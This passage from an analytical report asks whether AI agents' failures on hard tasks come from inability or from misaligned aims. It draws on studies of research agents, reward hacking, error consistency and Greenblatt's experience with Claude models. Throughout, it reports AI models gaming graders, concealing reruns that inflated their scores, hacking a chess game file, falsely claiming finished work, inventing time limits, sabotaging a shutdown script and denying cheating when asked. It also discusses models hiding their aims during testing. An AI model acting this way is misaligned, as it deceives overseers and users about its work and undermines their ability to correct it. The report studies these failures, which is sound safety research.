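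MAKER also received its strategy in advance. Its designers distinguish execution from *insight*, which is coming up with ideas and plans, and tested only execution. They have since tried having agents break up the problem themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way, or whether finding a good split would take too long.

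Many long projects are probably hard to split into separate steps. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent starting fresh at each step would lack that knowledge, and passing it all on would bring back the long context that splitting was meant to avoid.

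The billing job from the start of this report contains both kinds of work. The company could split the copying of records into small batches and check each one against the old database. But working out how two of the old tables fit together is a single judgement that the rest of the job depends on. Ten copies of the same model might misread the tables in the same way and all vote for the wrong answer.

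The build-up of small errors is therefore a poor excuse for corrupted records if the agent had those checks, and a better one for a misreading that later work made worse. If the company did not provide the checks, the slips may still have been honest mistakes, but they show a weakness in the company's setup as well as in the model.

Checks also change the likely cause of the remaining failures. The agent from the last section slips on 0.1% of steps and pursues a wrong aim in 2% of its runs, so on 1,000-step tasks a wrong aim causes about 3% of its failures. If checks catch 99% of the slips but none of the wrong aims, slips ruin only about 1% of runs, and wrong aims cause two-thirds of the remaining failures. The checks might catch some wrong aims too, and Meyerson and colleagues expect agents with tiny, narrow jobs to have less opportunity to do harm. But when a well-checked agent still fails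 at work that is easy to split, a random slip is no longer the obvious explanation.

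## Unfamiliar tasks and tasks that are hard to check

An engineer can catch an agent's mistakes only if there is a way to tell right steps from wrong ones. The company moving its billing records can compare each copied batch with the old database, but it has no similar test when it asks the agent which reports are still worth producing. That is a short task, since an experienced manager might finish it in an hour. But the request is vague, and the company may not learn for months whether the answer was good. A short task can also be hard because it is unlike anything in the model's training data, such as fixing a program in a language the company invented for its own use.

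Users can therefore give AI harder tasks without giving it longer ones. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can score is a poor guide to how often AI will fail at those harder tasks.

### Why checkable work improves first

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each of a model's attempts. The program can run tests on code, and it can check a mathematical proof or compare an answer with a known one. Nobody can write a program that scores the choice of a new research direction, and Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Developers can train on ratings from people or other models instead, but this training rewards whatever looks good to the rater.

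Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. AI companies have also deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, so ease of checking may not fully explain the faster progress there.

People who see a model write excellent code may expect equally good research from it, and they will be slow to learn otherwise if they can't recognise bad research. The user in the earlier example gains 100 points from a success, loses 50 from a failure and loses 10 to checking either way, so delegating is worthwhile only if the system succeeds at least 40% of the time. If it really succeeds 30% of the time, a user who notices every failure will stop delegating. A user who notices only half of the failures will put the success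 rate at 65% and carry on, expecting to gain about 38 points per task but actually losing 15 on average. Users can therefore delegate too much even if they respond rationally to the failures they notice.

### Tests of judgement and research

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff rated the designs and, Faisal reports, judged none good enough to use. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

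The designs are improving. A year earlier METR rated every model "clearly below the bar", and it now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve at them. The test of philosophical scoring is also hard to interpret, because a model that disagrees with people about an argument may have worse judgement or just a different view.

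*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not have memorised the answers or looked them up. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect a shift in the data given to a certain type of model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further money for computing and full access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

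The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the agents' software. Most colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Yet the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

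The agents started with reasonable ideas that resembled the original authors' own, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on shifts in data rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

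Both agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. They concede that they can't be sure, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

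Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way. The agents could not report failure without writing a paper, which may have pushed one towards its negative result. But when the researchers repeated the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same problems.

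Epoch AI's test came closer to having an answer key. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent paper's method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

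GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. It achieved 15% when compared at similar training times and without the gains it got from rerunning near-identical experiments. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. That result may understate what the model could do because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

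Unfamiliarity was only part of the difficulty, because the models struggled both to find a new idea and to carry out a known one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorised the human method but still failed to match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

The lack of a score can't explain these failures either, since the models could measure every method they tried. But each measurement required a training run, and the results varied by chance. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance, the best will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean, which can look like progress. A score therefore helps most when it takes little compute, arrives quickly and is free of noise.

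Even with a good measure of progress, a model may only recombine what it knows. The company Prime Intellect gave several models a research task with clear feedback, where they could improve their work step by step. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled published ones.

### Open problems that a computer can check

The best evidence that novelty alone does not make AI systems fail comes from mathematics. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. It also found an arrangement in 11 dimensions in which 593 equal spheres touch a central one of the same size, up from the previous record of 592. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people supply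 the problem and a program that scores answers. Language models propose changes to code, the program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals.

No training data contained the answers to these problems. But the models had learned from much related mathematics, so the problems were more familiar than a private programming language would be.

A reliable checker can also let a user get a correct answer from a system that rarely succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. A user who makes 10,000 independent attempts and checks them all by computer is more than 99.99% likely to end up with a correct proof. Without a checker, a user who picked one attempt at random would have only a one in 1,000 chance of being right.

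Generating many attempts and keeping those a checker accepts works only if the checker is very accurate. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about ten right answers and 100 wrong ones. More attempts don't improve that ratio. An AI reviewer would have to be far more accurate than this before anyone could find good research papers by generating thousands and keeping those it accepted.

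A model could therefore produce the mathematical results and still fail often on single attempts. The results also don't show that a model would do well on an equally original question in a field where nobody can check the answer. Competence failures should persist longest in work where users have to rely on one attempt and their own opinion of it.

### Reading the cause from a poor result

When experts disagree about what a good result looks like, they also disagree about whether a system failed. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated, so an ordinary rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad. The agents' papers were a clearer case because reviewers confidently gave them very low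 scores, but knowing that a paper is bad doesn't explain why it is bad.

Both of the Opus 4.8 agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 left, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Three explanations could have led to the same mediocre paper. The agent may have had no better ideas, which would be inability. It may have been able to do better with more work but not bothered, or it may have aimed only to hand in something that looked finished. The last two would be alignment failures on Leike's definition, because the agent would not have done the task as well as it could.

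Kirgis and colleagues favour an explanation based on inability, in which agents don't grasp how much they can do in an hour because they learn from human writing but work much faster than people. Some evidence supports this. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce every result, which an agent that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to do. The researchers also found no significant reward hacking.

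Effort seems to be part of the explanation. In trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Switching it on helped with both, but the agents still abandoned good ideas too early and stuck with bad ones. The researchers disagreed about the cause, suggesting a lack of creativity, short-sightedness and an inability to give up an early conclusion. Some also thought that settling too soon on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

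In Epoch AI's test, the evidence points more towards a wrong aim. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. But Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

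GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. It recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative finding for Kirgis and colleagues, but left out the reruns that had raised its score for Epoch AI. One possible reason is that Epoch AI set a number to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that reviewers would respect. This is a guess based on very few runs, but the difference suggests that an agent's honesty on one hard task is limited evidence about its aims on another. One failure can also involve both inability and a wrong aim, since GPT-5.6 Sol could not find a good method for Epoch AI's task and then presented a poor one as better than it was.

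### Whether inability is the less visible danger

Failures that are hard to recognise matter most in alignment research, which AI companies may increasingly hand over to AI systems. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that current systems often oversell their work, mostly on hard tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai distinguished two dangers of this handover. The systems might not try very hard relative to their drive to appear successful, or they might try hard but make innocent mistakes because they aren't good enough.

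Dai suggested that inability could be a more serious danger than misalignment because it is harder to see. Misalignment shows up even on fairly easy tasks, where people can notice it and developers can work on it. If developers fix it and systems then seem well aligned, those systems might still be unable to solve hard alignment problems reliably, and might produce solutions that look good to people and to the systems themselves.

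Dai is right that honest mistakes may give fewer warnings. A system that knows it is cutting corners may reveal this in its reasoning, as Fable 5 did. If a system believes a flawed proof is correct, its reasoning will contain no such admission, and asking it whether the proof is sound would not help.

However, a wrong aim may be just as hard to see on the tasks that matter. If overselling is most common where checking is hard, developers may remove the cases they can see on easy tasks but leave the others. This might even train systems to oversell only when nobody can tell. If systems seem well aligned on easy work, that would then be weak evidence that their remaining failures on hard work come from incompetence.

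Developers can also detect some inability by testing systems on research questions that experts have answered but not yet published, as Kirgis and colleagues did. A system that fails these tests should not be trusted with harder questions of the same kind. Passing them would be less informative, because no expert has solved the most important alignment problems, and a system could do well on every question with a known answer and still fail on those problems.

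## Whether errors on hard tasks are random or consistent

Repeating a task many times may help to show whether a bad result came from inability or a wrong aim. A system that steadily pursued a wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same way each time, whereas slips should differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues measured this variation in *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that errors vary more between attempts when a model reasons for longer or takes more actions. They inferred that future AI failures are likely to look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal, but their evidence supports this inference much less well than it supports the finding.

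### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The measurement uses two terms from statistics. *Bias* is the distance between a system's average answer and the correct one. *Variance* is how much the individual answers differ from that average. With a suitable definition of distance, they add up to the total error:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

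Error-incoherence = Variance / Error.

A score of 0 means the system makes exactly the same error every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error is variation around a correct average answer.

For a multiple-choice question with four options, we can write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. We measure the distance between two answers by adding up the squared differences. Suppose A is correct and a model picks B in all ten attempts. Its average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0), which differs from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), by 1 in two places, so bias² is 2. Variance is 0 because the model's answer never changes. A second model is also always wrong, but picks B four times and C and D three times each. Its average answer is (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so bias² is 1.34 and variance is 0.66. The table also includes two models that are right seven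 times in ten.

| Answers in ten attempts (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B four times, C three, D three | 1.34 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A seven times, B, C and D once each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A seven times, B three times | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The last model's wrong answers are all the same, yet its error-incoherence is 0.7. When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of its answers that are right. The score therefore depends on how often a model is wrong as well as on whether its errors resemble each other.

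For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic distance instead of squared differences. It gives different numbers, but they report the same trends with both.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The three commercial models also worked as agents on SWE-bench, where they tried to fix real software bugs, and the researchers recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed.

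The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at every question or task. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples before each question. In the main results for the commercial models, each model gave a probability for every option, so its answer could reflect uncertainty instead of being a guess.

On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the average length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This is the paper's most robust finding. Differences in accuracy do not explain it, because models were mostly less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, and lower accuracy by itself tends to reduce error-incoherence.

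However, models usually reason for longer on harder questions. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they divided runs by number of actions.

This comparison controls for the question's difficulty, but it does not show that long reasoning makes the answers less consistent. A model may reason for longer on the attempts where it is already uncertain between two options. Critics also pointed out that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can, which would be a fact about the question and not about the model. When the researchers raised a setting to make models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model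 except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning is therefore probably more a sign of uncertainty than a cause of inconsistent errors.

Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For the third model in the table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because nobody can undo the effects of one attempt before starting the next.

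### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. As models grew, bias fell at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hardest. Errors therefore became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models' errors did not become less consistent on the hardest questions.

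The rise may come largely from the way the score works. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They point out that when a model's most common answer is the right one, the logarithmic version of the score is close to 1 for that question, however rarely the model errs. They used the original code to score a hypothetical model that gives the right answer eight times in nine, and it came out as maximally incoherent. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scored only 0.125.

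The same thing happens over a whole set of questions. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions out of 100, errs 30% of the time on another 20, and gets the rest right. It averages 46 errors, six of them departures from its usual answer, so it scores about 6/46, or 13%. A larger model is always wrong on five questions and errs 10% of the time on the same 20. It averages seven errors, two of them departures, and scores 29%. The larger model's score is more than double the small model's, even though it departs from its usual answer a third as often.

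Graham and colleagues therefore tried four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three model families. They found the same on GPQA.

Both analyses can be right. Larger models contradict themselves less often, but a larger share of their errors may be departures from their usual answer, because there are fewer questions they always get wrong. That share is the relevant measure for explaining a failure that has already happened, but we can infer little from it about a model's aims. If consistent errors disappear when a model gets bigger, they were probably due to ignorance.

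### The survey and the synthetic optimizer

The paper's idea comes from an essay by one of its co-authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which proposed a "hot mess theory" in which more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by surveying 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some listed 60 organisms, people, institutions and AI models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well each entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of one fixed set of goals. None of them knew the hypothesis.

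Entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. This held among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, but the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people may find the plans of intelligent entities harder to understand and mistake that difficulty for incoherence. Critics added that simple things can look coherent just because they do so little. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how intelligent systems pursue goals, as opposed to how people see them.

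In the paper's *synthetic optimizer* experiment, Hägele and colleagues set the goal themselves, which was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. They trained small neural networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple program that moves towards that point step by step. Each network then started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each, relying on its own earlier predictions. They calculated bias and variance from where the network ended up relative to the lowest point.

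As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If large AI systems learn in the same order, most of their remaining failures should come from pursuing the right goal unreliably.

The networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so the variation came from the different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one task. Critics also objected that the small networks were biased because they were too weak to follow the program, not because they preferred another destination. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the distinction was unclear, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but the distinction matters for finding the cause of a failure. Using a larger network fixed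 the bias in this experiment, whereas making a system more capable would not by itself correct a wrong aim.

### The inference about industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues describe their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look "more like industrial accidents" than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. They imagine, for example, an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

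An important exception to this inference is a system trained on a badly chosen objective, which it may pursue consistently. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the gap between what the system does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what people wanted. They believe the second gap was small on their tasks, most of which have answer keys or tests. Where training objectives are poor, they worry that this second gap will account for most of the error as models improve, because the other sources of error will shrink. They therefore think research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important. The exception probably covers much of the hard-to-check work that developers use ratings to train models to do.

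Critics thought that extrapolating from small networks and multiple-choice tests to superintelligent systems was unjustified. Sohl-Dickstein answered that measured trends in small models often continue in much larger ones and are a better guide than thought experiments. Critics also argued that AI companies are working hard to build systems that pursue goals coherently over long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies are trying to reduce the total number of errors, not to change the mix of bias and variance. On this view, the systems will make far fewer errors, but it is an open question whether the remaining ones will be random or consistent.

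In response to the dispute, Hägele and colleagues renamed their measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence", because many readers had taken the original name to mean a general lack of purpose. They also revised the paper to state that the effect of model size depends on the experiment. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that parts of the first blog post about the paper were sloppy. He still considers the effect of task length extremely robust, and expects errors to become more scattered as smarter models take on more complex tasks.

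### Scattered results from a steady aim

Error-incoherence compares results, and the same aim can produce different results on different runs. Suppose the billing job involves ten reports, and an agent whose only aim is to make the work look finished leaves a different five of them broken on each run. Over many runs, each report works half the time, and the agent's error-incoherence is 0.5. An honest agent that breaks five random reports by mistake on each run would get the same score. Some aims also call for unpredictable behaviour, as when a poker player bluffs at random.

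Results can also vary between runs when the agent persists with one approach in each run. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one difficult programming problem. Each run's best score fell between 68.3 and 100, and the gaps persisted even after the agents had used much more computing power. Each run tended to keep refining one family of ideas. All eight runs had the same goal, a high score, but an agent that settled on a different wrong goal in each run could presumably pursue it just as persistently. Its failures would look random across runs, but any single run could do as much harm as a run by an agent whose wrong goal never changed.

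Models that have learned to misbehave can also be erratic. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code. When asked 20 times who it was, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities. When asked whether it had goals its developers did not intend, it once answered that it always strove for maximum power and another time that it wanted to make the world a better place. The training had also damaged this model's ability, since it did markedly worse than the original on a mathematics test. But its bad answers were hardly all honest mistakes, and a model like this could cause alignment failures without any stable goal.

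A system could also hide a wrong aim during testing. If it behaved well in every test, its only errors there would be unintended, and they would be random. Sohl-Dickstein replied that deception would show up as bias, because the system would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is right only if the measurements include times when the system acts on its real aim.

Scattered errors can have several causes, even when no bad aim is involved. A post titled *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of something it read earlier, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that understands the situation but has the wrong priorities. The author predicts that losing track explains most of the rise in error-incoherence on long tasks, and suggests testing this by reminding the agent of the relevant facts just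 before it acts, but reports no such tests. If the prediction is right, the rise would mostly reflect limited ability, which fits the incompetence explanation well.

### Consistent errors from ignorance

A model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time. A model that knows the right answer may also be consistently marked wrong if the answer key contains an error, and Hägele and colleagues assume that their keys contain none. Unclear instructions can also produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Graham and colleagues recount an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down before they had finished their work. The sabotage looked like self-preservation, but it largely stopped when other researchers made clear in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

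Cai and colleagues found direct evidence that very hard tasks can produce consistent failure. They had three Qwen3.5 models try to satisfy as many conditions as possible in randomly generated logic puzzles. The puzzles had between 10 and 100,000 variables, and the models attempted each size between eight and 32 times. They scored each attempt from 0, for random guessing, to 1, for the result of a strong conventional solver.

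Scores varied most when a model averaged about 0.5. Every run did well on the easiest puzzles, and every run failed in much the same way on the hardest. The models failed consistently on the largest puzzles because those were far too hard for them, and nothing suggests that the models had some other goal.

This suggests that the rise Hägele and colleagues found has a limit. Errors may become more scattered as a task approaches the edge of a model's ability, then more consistent as it moves beyond that ability. Hägele and colleagues measure the share of error that varies, while the other study measures the spread of scores, but both measures are zero for a model that always fails in the same way. Cai and colleagues expect the variation to persist in research as models improve because people will move on to harder problems, which is the harder-tasks reply again.

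### Evidence from newer models

The models tested in *The Hot Mess of AI* came out in the first half of 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. Several later studies measure variation in newer models, but none repeats the whole decomposition on them.

Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, 175 questions. They chose short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, so that a model's answers would have little reason to vary. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. All 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

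Some of the inconsistency in earlier research may therefore have come from questions that were vague or on which a model had no preference. But Graham and colleagues caution that a good result on their test does not prove a model is coherent. The test's questions are also much easier than a two-day programming job, so the results provide little evidence about errors on long tasks.

Agents vary considerably more. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently, and that newer models are not reliably more consistent. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

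In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model called GLM-5.1 attempted 32 programming scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The scenario it never passed therefore accounts for at most a quarter of its failures. GPT-5's failures were much more consistent on tasks near its time horizon, where about two-thirds of them came from tasks it never completed. The researchers chose GLM-5.1 partly because it was unreliable enough to show variation, so the difference between the two models does not show a trend.

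Agents also differed greatly on the scientific programming tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026). In 28% of model-task pairs, the first three valid attempts included both a success and a failure. Gemini had mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks and Astra on eight. A low count can come from mostly consistent failure as well as mostly consistent success. These figures record only success or failure, so they cannot show whether two failed runs went wrong in the same way.

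### Inferring a cause from the pattern

How strongly a consistent failure suggests a wrong aim depends on how often failures from incompetence are consistent too. Suppose a fifth of an agent's failures come from a stable wrong aim, and 80% of those are on tasks the agent fails every time.

| Honest failures that are on tasks the agent always fails | Chance of a wrong aim if the agent always fails the task | Chance of a wrong aim if it sometimes succeeds |
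|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds, as for GPT-5 near its horizon | 23% | 13% |
| One quarter, the most possible for GLM-5.1 | 44% | 6% |

The first row is more typical of tasks at the edge of an agent's ability. There, a consistent failure barely raises the chance of a wrong aim above the initial 20%. In the second row, most failures from incompetence are occasional slips, so a consistent failure is stronger evidence of a wrong aim, though incompetence is still the more likely explanation.

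Scattered failures are some evidence against a stable wrong aim in both rows, but much weaker evidence against an aim that changes with circumstances. An agent that works honestly and fakes a result only when it gets stuck would succeed on some runs and cheat on others. Its failures would look random even though a wrong aim had caused them.

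## Why hard tasks also bring out cheating

An agent that cheats only when it gets stuck will cheat most on hard tasks, because it gets stuck on them most often. If agents behave this way, hard tasks lead to alignment failures as well as honest ones, so a task's difficulty does not by itself favour incompetence as the explanation for a failure.

Palisade Research told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board (Ward, 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). Its inability to beat Stockfish does not explain why it edited the file.

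### What an agent gains by faking

Suppose an agent's honest attempt at a training task succeeds with probability *p*, and the grader accepts a faked result with probability *g*. The agent earns one point for each result the grader accepts. If it admits failure whenever it gets stuck, it earns *p* on average. If it fakes a result instead, it earns

*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*,

so faking adds (1 − *p*)*g*. With *g* at 30%, that is 0.03 points on a task the agent can do 90% of the time and 0.27 points on one it can do 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did before a high score, so the harder task encourages faking nine times as strongly. The model never has to work out that faking pays.

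Difficulty affects how much an agent gains from faking, but whether it gains at all depends on the grading, because a grader can deduct points for the fakes it catches. If the deduction is *c* and a fraction *g* of fakes get through, faking raises the expected score only while *c* is below *g*/(1 − *g*). When 30% get through, a deduction of 0.43 points is enough to remove the incentive. When 80% get through, as they might on work that is hard to check, the deduction has to be four times the reward for success.

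Some evidence suggests that training works this way. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with what the grader rewards. The model tended to do what the grader rewarded, and this tendency grew as training went on.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check. According to Rogero, Thaman linked reinforcement learning to higher rates of reward hacking and found that models that did not cheat on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. In 72% of cheating cases, the model's reasoning included a rationale, and models often presented the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Some models may have misunderstood what the task allowed, which would make those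 cases mistakes.

### One heavy user's account

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives the fullest description of this behaviour in everyday work, drawing mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models oversold their work. They also stopped early while claiming to have finished, and sometimes cheated without saying so, mostly on large, difficult or hard-to-check tasks. On some kinds of very hard task, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

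Opus 4.5 tended to skip the trickier parts of a job, where it was more likely to fail and nobody would immediately notice an omission. To stop it finishing early, Greenblatt required it to declare that it had completed a checklist before it could exit, but it sometimes did so falsely. It also cited time limits that did not exist. He guesses that training had rewarded models for leaving out the parts where a failure would be obvious.

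Several of Greenblatt's examples mix inability with a wrong aim. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation while waiting for another, and to let users interrupt it at certain points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said that it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it removed only some of them, again without mentioning that the work was incomplete.

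The model could tell that it had not finished converting the program, since it said so when asked. Lack of ability could therefore easily explain the incomplete conversion, but not the misleading summary. Greenblatt suggests that the model may also have avoided changing the existing tests because training had punished that as cheating. If so, training meant to prevent one kind of reward hacking helped to cause a different failure.

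Other cases are harder to classify. On hard problems with complicated constraints, the models often relaxed the constraints until the result had no value. Greenblatt thinks they partly failed to understand the problem and partly didn't check whether the change was reasonable, possibly because they got away with such changes in training. For many of his examples, he says he cannot tell how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability. He also doubts that the models have a coherent bad goal, and thinks it more likely that they have a patchwork of habits that scored well in training.

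All this is one person's experience, and Greenblatt's usage is unusual because he often gives agents very hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised. He expects the problems to be much rarer for people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming. He also moved to different work around the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't be sure that Opus 4.6 cheats more than Opus 4.5 did.

Other evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond one user. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce. It found high rates of false claims of success and classed nearly 2% of sessions as severe misconduct. Greenblatt's models usually admitted a problem when he asked about it directly, but other models may not. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the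 UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked.

### Why fixed tests can mislead

Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led Greenblatt to expect much better behaviour than he saw. One of his explanations for the difference is that misalignment shows up most on tasks that are hard for a model, and which tasks are hard changes as models improve. A test that uses the same tasks every year will therefore miss it. This is the harder-tasks reply applied to misalignment instead of incompetence.

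Suppose every version of an agent fakes a result in a fifth of the runs where it gets stuck. An early version gets stuck on half of a developer's test tasks, so it cheats in 10% of runs. A later version gets stuck on only 5% of them, so it cheats in 1%. The developer reports a tenfold improvement, though the agent is no more honest than before. Users who have moved on to harder tasks, where the new version gets stuck half the time, still see it cheat in 10% of runs.

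In this example, cheating accounts for a fifth of the runs without an honest success, whether the tasks are easy or hard. The original claim, that people should grow more suspicious of each failure as models improve, depended on failures caused by a wrong aim staying constant while failures caused by incompetence became rarer. If agents cheat when they are stuck, both kinds of failure become rarer on old tasks and more common again on harder ones.

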